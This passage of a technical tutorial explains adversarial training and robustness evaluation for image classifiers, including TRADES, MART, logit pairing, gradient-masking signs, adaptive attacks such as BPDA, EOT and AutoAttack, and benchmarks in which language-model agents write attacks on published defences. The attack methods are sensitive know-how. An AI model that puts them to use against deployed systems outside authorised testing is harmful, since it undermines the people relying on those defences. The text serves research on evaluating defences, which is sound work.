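The first step does not depend on whether the clean prediction is correct, so the expression does not contain the label y. Unlabelled images can therefore contribute to this term.

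For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replaced the product of scores with a divergence between the two predictions and moved β in front of it:

loss = −log p_y(x) + β · max over x′ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

KL(p ‖ q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities and p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the worst copy, the clean loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With β = 6, the total loss is 1.46.

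Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two classes, no better bound of this kind holds for every dataset and classifier, but the bound can be loose in a particular case. For a network that separates 1s from 3s in MNIST, they computed a bound of about 1.2%, roughly twice the measured robust error of 0.6%. The multi-class version is a heuristic that the theorem doesn't cover.

### An attack that needs a small push

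The inner attack in TRADES tries to change the prediction, whatever the label. On CIFAR-10, each training step goes as follows:

1. Add a small random offset to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.001.
2. Take ten PGD steps of size 0.007 within a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), following the gradient of the divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions instead of the gradient of the label loss.
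3. Update the network's weights once, using the clean loss plus β times the divergence.

Without the offset, the TRADES attack would never move, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean image and so has zero gradient there. FGSM can start from the clean image because the label loss usually has a nonzero gradient there. A tiny offset is enough for TRADES because the attack uses only the gradient's sign, so it takes a full step however small the gradient is.

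The random offset can also start the attack in the wrong direction. In a two-class linear model, the offset is equally likely to raise or lower the correct class's score, and the attack then continues in the same direction. If that score is 2 and the attacker can shift it by 2, lowering it to 0 gives a divergence of 0.33. Raising it to 4 makes the network more confident in the right answer and gives a divergence of only 0.13, but the attack would end at this weaker maximum from half of all starting points.

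### What β does to the two errors

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested it with 20-step PGD. The boundary error in the table is the accuracy on clean examples minus the accuracy under attack.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 51.9% |
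| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18.2 points and reduces clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6.0 points of robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 5.3, and the last step in the table loses twice as much clean accuracy as it gains in robust accuracy. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7% over the same range, while clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point.

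With β = 6 and a much wider network, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Mądry's network, trained only on adversarial examples, scored 87.30% and 47.04% in the same comparison. TRADES was therefore 9.6 points better on robust accuracy and 2.4 points worse on clean accuracy, though stronger attacks later lowered its robust accuracy. TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a black-box contest with about 2,000 submissions.

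### Why β is not an adversarial share

The adversarial share w divides a fixed total weight between two label losses. β multiplies a different kind of term, and it has no upper limit. Rewriting the mixed loss makes the relation clearer:

(1 − w) · clean loss + w · adversarial loss = clean loss + w · (adversarial loss − clean loss)

The mixed loss is the clean loss plus w times the rise in label loss that the attack causes. In the two-class example, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so the rise is 0.405. The divergence averages the rise over all labels, weighting each label by its probability in the clean prediction, which gives 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−1.386) = 0.226.

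If the network is completely certain of the correct class on the clean image, the rise and the divergence are equal. TRADES with β = 1 then has the same loss as training on adversarial examples only, and β = 6 has no counterpart in the weighted loss, because w can't exceed 100%. The wide network's results are roughly consistent with this. With β = 1 it scored 88.6% on clean images and 49.1% under PGD, and its robust accuracy was much closer to that of purely adversarial training than the β = 6 network's was.

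At w = 100%, the network still learns the labels from attacked images, but when β is very large, the easiest solution is for the network to give every image the same prediction. A network that always assigns 10% to each of ten classes has a divergence of zero but an adversarial label loss of 2.3. The penalty is also zero for an image that the network misclassifies with the same predicted probabilities before and after the attack.

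### MART and later variants

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested whether misclassified training images need separate treatment. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD and set aside the 13% of training images it got wrong, plus an equal number it got right. Retraining the network without perturbing the misclassified images sharply reduced its robustness, while leaving the correctly classified images unperturbed had little effect. Adding a divergence penalty helped both groups, but helped the misclassified images more.

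Their method, MART, scales the penalty accordingly:

loss = −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − m) + β · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

where m is the largest probability that the network gives to any wrong class on the attacked image. An image whose correct class has a clean probability of 0.95 receives 5% of the full penalty, and one with 0.2 receives 80%. MART also replaces the clean label loss with an adversarial one, so a consistently wrong answer still raises the loss.

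Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, found that TRADES was unstable on ImageNet and failed to converge. They attribute this to the divergence, which sums over 1,000 classes. Nearly all of these classes have tiny probabilities, which can dominate the total. This may not be the whole explanation. If p and q are a class's probabilities on the clean and attacked copies, and p is held fixed, the slope of the divergence with respect to that class's raw score on the attacked copy is q − p, which is tiny when both probabilities are. Wu and colleagues compared internal features instead of class probabilities. Under a targeted 1,000-step attack at ε = 16/255, their 152-layer network scored 44.2%, compared with 42.1% for standard adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 60.4% compared with 57.6%.

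Recent variants change what the perturbed prediction should match. *Robust Alignment*, the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues that shrank the perturbations of boundary images, also creates two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping, attacks both, and blends the attacked versions. It then penalises differences between the prediction on the blend and the same blend of the predictions on the two unattacked versions. If those predictions give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the target for an equal blend is 0.8. With the smaller perturbations and this penalty, the method achieved a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than four standard baselines and 14 newer methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

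A clean prediction can be a poor target if it is wrong. Some methods therefore use inverse adversarial examples, which are images changed to make the network more confident in the correct class. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, found that these changes shift the network's attention from the object to the background. Removing the background lowered accuracy for many ImageNet classes and raised it for some others, so the background can be either useful or misleading. Their method estimates which is true for each image and corrects the target accordingly. It was the most robust of the methods they compared on CIFAR and ImageNet, and it also improved clean accuracy.

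### The rise and fall of adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues had tried a simpler penalty in March 2018, ten months before TRADES. Logits are the raw class scores before softmax. Adversarial logit pairing keeps both label losses, with equal weight, and adds the squared distance between the two lists of logits:

loss = mixed loss + β · average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

where z(x) is the list of logits for image x. On MNIST the penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 93.2% to 96.4%. The result that drew attention was on ImageNet, where no defence had scored above 1.5% against multi-step attacks at ε = 16/255. Using 50 graphics processors for about six days, Kannan and colleagues reached 3.9% with mixed PGD training and 27.9% with pairing, at a clean accuracy of 72%. These figures were the worst results over eight types of attack, but every attack aimed at a particular wrong class and none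 took more than ten steps.

Their result for "logit squeezing" looks like a warning in hindsight. They trained an MNIST network on noisy images with a penalty on the size of the logits and no adversarial examples. It scored 86.4% under PGD, not far below adversarial training.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 in the released evaluation code lowered accuracy considerably. Their own PGD attack, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

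Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence and said the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also objected that Engstrom's team had tested a model trained with pairing but without the adversarial label loss, whereas the original paper mainly recommended using both.

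Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained several versions themselves and tested a released model for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes. All the attacks in the table targeted a random wrong class, with ε = 16/255.

| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Pairing, released model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Mixed | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
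| Mixed with pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial only with pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The released model did best under the short attack but worst of the five defended models under the long one. Its high clean accuracy comes partly from earlier training on the full ImageNet. Adding pairing to mixed training did raise accuracy under attack by about four points, but Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the model was really more robust or pairing had only made the attack's search harder. Logit squeezing fared much worse, with its accuracy on MNIST falling from 70.6% under the default attack to 5.0% under one with larger steps and 10,000 restarts.

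Xie and Yuille rebuilt logit pairing on ImageNet with the published settings. Their network scored 38.1% under a 10-step attack and 2.1% under 2,000 steps, so the released model's weakness was probably not specific to that model. When they changed the settings one at a time, the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of processors made little difference, but training with 30 attack steps instead of 10 raised accuracy under the long attack from 3.3% to 23.0%. Even then, pairing was only 2.1 points better than the mixed loss alone, and with separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images it was 3 points worse.

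The pairing penalty is low whenever the training attack fails to move the logits, so a network can reduce it through gradient masking instead of robustness. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that pairing sometimes made it lower close to the image and bumpier overall. Attacks needed more steps but still succeeded. A low, flat loss near the data is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the loss may still be high elsewhere in the perturbation budget. A network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking its logits. Dividing them all by ten cuts the penalty by a factor of 100 without changing any prediction, although the label losses discourage this because they reward confidence.

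Pairing still had some value. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) reports that a released Tiny ImageNet model trained with pairing changed its predictions 41% less often under gradual alterations such as noise, blur and weather effects.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) penalised departures from linearity in the loss near the training images, instead of differences between predictions. Like GradAlign, this aims to keep the gradients informative for attacks. The paper's ImageNet network reached 47% accuracy under a strong untargeted attack, though with a perturbation budget of 4/255, a quarter of that used for logit pairing.

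TRADES passed the kind of test that logit pairing had failed. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 1,000, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 56.61% to 56.43%. The theory can't explain why TRADES did better, because its bound assumes that training finds the true worst case. The smaller perturbation budget is a more likely reason, since Xie and Yuille found that even mixed training with shared normalisation held up against long attacks on ImageNet when they halved ε to 8/255.

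## Adaptive attacks and how a claim of robustness is tested

Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered the TRADES network's accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. But the longer attack used the same loss and the same update rule. When Croce and Hein (2020) tested the network with four different attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, its accuracy fell to 53.1%.

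Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a failed attack doesn't prove that an image is safe. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender changes the defence, the attacker has to reconsider the attack. They compare a final adaptive attack to a test set. A researcher who keeps adjusting a defence until PGD fails has fitted the defence to PGD, and needs a new attack to find out whether the result holds more generally. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because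 a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

### Building the test

A test starts from a claim that is precise enough to refute, such as 90% accuracy under L-infinity changes of up to 0.031 against an attacker with full access to the model. The attacker then searches the paper and the code for reasons the defence might fail. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) recommends starting with plain gradient descent on the whole defence, including any step that preprocesses the image, and adding complications only if that fails. A simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails. Complicated defences also tend to depend on one or two parts, so attacking those parts may be enough.

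The attacker also needs a loss that rises as the attack gets closer to success. The standard loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, doesn't always do this. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and nine wrong classes about 0.099 each. The loss is 2.21, but the network still classifies the input correctly. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55, so the network is wrong even though the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises the standard loss would choose the first perturbation and fail.

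Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. The margin, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, avoids the problem in this example because it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. It is −0.11 for the first perturbation and +0.20 for the second.

The standard loss has another weakness. When a network is extremely confident, the probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient becomes zero. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved almost nothing. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD work again. Their own loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), doesn't depend on the scale of the logits at all:

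DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 12, 9 and 2 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −3/10 = −0.3. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the DLR at −0.3. If an attack changes the logits to 8, 10 and 2, the DLR rises to +0.25, and the positive sign means the network misclassifies the input.

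Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient, such as compressing the image before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues attack such defences with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence forwards, but replaces the step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient backwards. If the step only cleans up the image, its output is close to its input, so the attacker can treat the two as equal when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, and the attack may need more iterations, but over many iterations the gradient is usually good enough.

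Other defences are randomised, so the gradient differs each time it is computed. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws. Suppose one pixel's gradient is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign 58% of the time, the average of 10 draws 74%, and the average of 20 draws 81%.

Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge. Croce and Hein warn that the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength, because with a fixed step size the loss typically levels off after a few steps. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the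 best loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

Random restarts help when an attack's success depends on its starting point. If an attack on an image succeeds from one random start in ten, a single run fails 90% of the time, 20 runs all fail 12% of the time, and 100 runs almost never all fail.

An attack that doesn't use the network's gradients can succeed where all of these fail. Square Attack changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps each change that brings the network closer to a mistake, using only the network's output scores. A transfer attack, which uses adversarial examples made on another network, also doesn't need the gradients of the network being tested.

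An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 30 of 100 images, and both fool it on 10 of the same images. Accuracy is 70% under each attack alone, but the network classifies only 50 images correctly under both, so the robust accuracy to report is 50%.

### Signs that the gradients mislead

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

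1. One-step attacks do more damage than multi-step ones. An attack with many steps ought to be stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
3. Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. The attacker could then replace the image with a picture of something else, so the fault must lie in the search.
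4. Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. A much larger budget hardly raises the attack's success rate.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds a sixth, a large gap between accuracy under a reasonable one-step attack and accuracy under a much stronger attack. Its experiments showed this gap in two published variants of adversarial training, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation. On the Adversarial Interpolation network, PGD didn't bring accuracy to zero even with no limit on the perturbation.

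These signs are a matter of degree. In Croce and Hein's tests, the best gradient attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network to 89.8%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 88.6%. This is the second sign on the list and suggests some masking, but 88.6% is only about one point below the network's published accuracy of 89.6%.

The absence of warning signs is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Carlini and colleagues say that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item on their 2019 evaluation checklist. Durgule recorded whole PGD runs on two Fashion-MNIST networks, one adversarially trained with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. The networks had similar loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients, but their robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the first mistake distinguished them better.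 Smooth, well-behaved gradients therefore mean that an attack can function properly, but the network's accuracy under that attack still has to be measured.

### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out ensemble adversarial training because it claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking caused by the design of the defence itself. Some defences shattered the gradient by including a step with no useful slope, others made the gradient random, and a third group used a long chain of computations that made it vanish or explode.

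| Defence | How it works | What overcame it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel into a string of 0s and 1s | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress the image or rebuild it from clean patches | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | High-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
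| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches units off at random | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (MNIST) | Replaces the image with a generated one | BPDA, with partial success | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on another network's adversarial examples and its own one-step ones | – | 15% |
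| PGD adversarial training | Trains on multi-step examples | – | 47% |

The datasets and budgets vary, so the rows don't form a ranking. For example, the budget for cascade adversarial training is 0.015, about half that for PGD adversarial training.

In several of the original evaluations, researchers had considered the kind of attack that later worked but had not run it. The inventors of random resizing thought about attacking many random patterns at once but dismissed this as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues did it using EOT and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. PixelDefend's inventors had likewise ruled out an attack through the whole defence because of vanishing gradients. BPDA avoided this problem and reduced accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

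Thermometer encoding is the most instructive case here because its inventors combined it with adversarial training. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. Raising the value to 0.69 doesn't change the code, but at 0.71 a seventh 1 appears. The slope is therefore zero except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. Under an attack the inventors designed to work directly on the codes, the encoding alone gave 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Adding seven-step adversarial training raised this to 80%, which would have been far above Mądry's result.

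In the original paper, an attacker without access to the defended network did better than one with full access, which was already a warning. Adversarial examples from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%.

For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with ramps. For a pixel value x and a threshold of k/l, where l is the number of levels, the ramp is

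min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Rounding this up to the next whole number gives back the original code. (Their paper says to round down, which would turn almost every entry into 0.) For a pixel at 0.66, the first six ramps have a slope of 1, so the attack has a gradient to follow. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1% at half the original budget and to 0% at the full budget. With adversarial training, it fell from 80% to 30%.

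The encoding left the network less robust than one trained with PGD alone. Its training used the special attack, which was relatively weak, and never included the perturbations that BPDA finds.

The robustness claim for PGD training held up because nothing in the network or its training broke the gradients. Athalye and colleagues' attacks fooled the network on many images, but no more often than Mądry and colleagues had reported in their original evaluation, which had also checked for all five signs of gradient masking. Adding PixelDefend to the trained network did not make it more robust.

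### Thirteen defences from 2020

Testing new defences against adaptive attacks then became normal. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no new defences had faced one in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were robust as a result, they selected thirteen accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the field's main conferences, each illustrating a different idea. They kept all thirteen in the study, whatever the outcome.

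All thirteen defences fell well below their claimed accuracy under the attacks, and most did no better than an ordinary baseline model. The inventors of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

None of this required new techniques. The inventors had often reused, unchanged, an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues tag each of the thirteen cases with the lessons it illustrates. In seven, one lesson was to attack the full defence, or a close approximation, rather than leave out a component. In six, it helped to target the most important parts of the defence. Six needed a better objective, such as aiming for a chosen wrong class. In five, the inventors had used a loss that didn't measure the attack's success well. In five, a different optimiser or better settings made the difference.

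The remaining lesson concerns adversarial training and applies to three of the thirteen defences. Researchers often claim that combining their defence with adversarial training gives more robustness than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training couldn't reliably find adversarial examples once the other defence was added.

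One of the three is k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which its inventors designed to mask gradients. It replaces ReLU units with layers that keep only their k largest values and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input can change which units are set to zero.

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, with values 1.00 and 0.99, and k is 1, so only the larger value is kept. The next layer multiplies A by +3 and B by −3 to get the score of the correct class, which is 3.00 because only A is kept. The gradient assumes that A stays ahead, so it predicts that lowering A by 0.02 will lower the score by 0.06. But this change lets B overtake A, and the score drops to −2.97. An attacker who relies on the gradient can't tell that such a small change would succeed.

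A gradient-free attacker can find out which way to move the input by trying many nearby inputs and averaging their scores. If random changes shift A by up to 0.1 in either direction, A stays ahead 55% of the time and the average score is 0.39. After A drops by 0.02, it stays ahead only 45% of the time and the average is −0.24. The average falls by 0.62, ten times the drop calculated from the gradient, so the attacker can tell which direction to take.

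Croce and Hein's tests of a k-WTA network on CIFAR-10 fit this account. The published robust accuracy was 52.4%. Auto-PGD reduced it to 40.0% with the standard loss and 32.3% with a version of the DLR loss. FAB, a gradient attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, didn't fool the network on any additional images. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.4%.

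A second member of the group, ME-Net, deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. With adversarial training, its published accuracy was 52.8%, but Croce and Hein measured 26.3%. Both networks scored well below the 44.0% that Croce and Hein measured for plain PGD training.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without having to tune it. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

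1. Auto-PGD with the standard loss, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, for 100 steps toward each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, also for 100 steps toward each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Testing one image takes up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. The variety matters because individual attacks failed badly on some networks, but all four never failed badly on the same network.

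AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 networks from published defences. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10. The budget is 8/255 for most rows and a nearly identical 0.031 for TRADES and k-WTA.

| Network | Clean | Published robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, standard loss | AutoAttack |
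|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, PGD training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% |
| Qin, local linearisation | 86.3% | 52.8% | 55.7% | 52.8% |
| Shafahi, free training | 86.1% | 46.2% | 43.7% | 41.5% |
| Wong, one step with random start | 83.3% | 46.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% |
| Feature Scattering | 90.0% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 90.3% | 68.7% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
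| k-WTA | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 18.5% |

The main comparison does not include MART. Qin's network was the only one whose published figure held up, and its developers had already attacked it using 200-step PGD and 180 restarts.

Several years of stronger attacks have lowered the original estimates of accuracy under attack for the first five networks by only zero to five points. The networks are still weak in absolute terms. Mądry's network misclassifies 56% of the test images under attack, and 43 of those 56 points are images that it classifies correctly when they are unaltered. Wong's network belongs in this group although it trained on one-step examples. A one-step inner attack can therefore produce real robustness if training avoids the collapse.

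Defences that rely on masking alone lost almost all their robust accuracy. Besides the cases from 2018, Croce and Hein's results include two CIFAR-10 networks that fell from 32.3% to 0.3% and from 31.4% to 0.0%, and an MNIST network that fell from 64.3% to zero.

The last three rows of the table lie in between. Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation are forms of adversarial training, and they kept about 36% accuracy, so the training had some effect. But their published figures were well above Mądry's, while their real robustness is lower than his. The fourth column would have revealed the overestimates. For the first five networks, Auto-PGD with the standard loss comes within three points of the full AutoAttack. For the last three, the gap is between 21 and 35 points, so the standard loss was a poor guide to where the adversarial examples were.

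Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and stronger attacks on particular networks do exist. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu attack the features inside a network by training small additional classifiers on the outputs of its inner layers, then looking for perturbations that fool those classifiers. They tested seven defences that had done well against PGD, including Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, and found that disrupting the inner features often made the final answer wrong too. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard, which then covered more than 120 defences, lists the best known accuracy of each one next to its AutoAttack accuracy because such stronger attacks exist.

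Researchers still use AutoAttack in 2026, though not always in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests several top-ranked RobustBench networks without FAB and on only a quarter of the test images, to save computation. With 2,500 images instead of 10,000, the sampling error on an accuracy of 70% rises from about 0.5 to 0.9 points, enough to obscure the small differences between leading methods. Leaving out FAB is probably harmless for these networks, where it added nothing. It is riskier for a new defence, because FAB was the strongest single attack on several networks with masked gradients in Croce and Hein's tests.

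### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied. That is a good argument against relying on a fixed program such as AutoAttack. It is a weaker argument against using an AI agent, a language model that can run code and revise its own work, because an agent can read the paper describing each defence and write a different attack for it.

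Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, turned this into a benchmark. The agent receives a paper on an image defence and its code, and has to produce images that fool the defended classifier. The researchers narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code, but most wouldn't run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. That left 51 implementations from 46 papers. Only a few of these are variants of adversarial training, since an attack on one would probably work on the others. Another 24 defences, with short code that is easy to analyse, came from a self-study course.

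In the first results, from March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. The best agent on the real defences broke 21%. Giving the agent the published attack on a defence, where one existed, didn't significantly improve its success rate, so the messy research code may have been a bigger obstacle than not knowing how to attack. Carlini and colleagues add that a success on the benchmark doesn't prove the original defence is broken, because they may have simplified it or used poor settings.

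The figures were higher in the final version of the paper later that year. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the course defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still cites a four- to sixfold gap between exercises and real code, but the gap was only 2.4-fold for the combined agents. *Auto-ART* proposes a new benchmark built from code released after the models' training cutoff, so that an agent can't have seen a published attack beforehand.

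Agents in late 2026 are much more capable than those of 2025, so 37% probably underestimates what they can do now. In *Claudini*, from March 2026, agents wrote new attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although they did much worse without the code of earlier attacks to build on. Tramèr's claim is no longer strictly true, because agents have adapted attacks to individual defences without human help. However, an agent's failure to break a defence is no better proof of robustness than a person's.

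## Why robustness stays limited: unseen attacks, data and model size

Testing a network with a stronger attack measures its robustness more accurately but doesn't make it more robust. Under AutoAttack, Mądry's CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 56% of the test images, even though the attack stays within the norm and budget used in training. Attacks that slightly exceed that budget, or change the image in some other way, cause more errors.

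### Budgets the network did not train on

Kurakin and colleagues drew ε at random because training at one fixed value made a network robust only at that value. A budget of 8/255 permits every change that a budget of 2/255 permits, so a network that resisted all changes within the larger budget would also resist those within the smaller one. Robustness at a single ε is therefore a sign of a weak inner attack, and the one-step training of Teymourian and colleagues later produced the same limited robustness.

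Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD and found that accuracy was at least as high at smaller perturbation budgets as at the one used in training. Accuracy was lower at larger budgets, and on MNIST it fell sharply just above the training ε of 0.3.

Hou and Liu trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 at each of several budgets, then tested every version at all of them with 20-step PGD, covering budgets both smaller and larger than the one used in training.

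| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Drawn at random | 87.6% | 83.8% | 78.6% | 67.0% | 39.2% |
| Network told the budget | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

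Training at a perturbation budget of 8/255 also protects against attacks at every smaller budget, but clean accuracy is 9 points lower than with training at 1/255. A network trained at 1/255 has only 20.5% accuracy against attacks at 8/255. Drawing the budget at random during training gives 3.5 points more clean accuracy than training at a fixed 8/255, but 3.9 points less accuracy against attacks at 8/255.

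The last row shows Hou and Liu's own network, which has the advantage of being given the attack size. Even so, on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder task, the wide version scored just 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained only at that attack size.

### Other kinds of change

Changing the attack's norm can remove the protection altogether. In Tsipras and colleagues' classification problem, an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.6 ruins the 100 weak features but can't flip the strong one.

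If an attacker has an L1 budget of 2, the absolute changes to all the features can add up to at most 2. That is enough to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so the accuracy of a classifier that relies on this feature drops from 95% to zero. A classifier that uses the sum of the weak features is still right 99.7% of the time, because for an example of class +1 this sum has mean 30 and standard deviation 10, and the attacker can lower it by only 2.

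Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that no classifier can avoid this conflict. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier's error is at least 50%, so none does better than one that always gives the same answer. They proved a similar limit for L-infinity changes paired with small rotations and shifts of the image.

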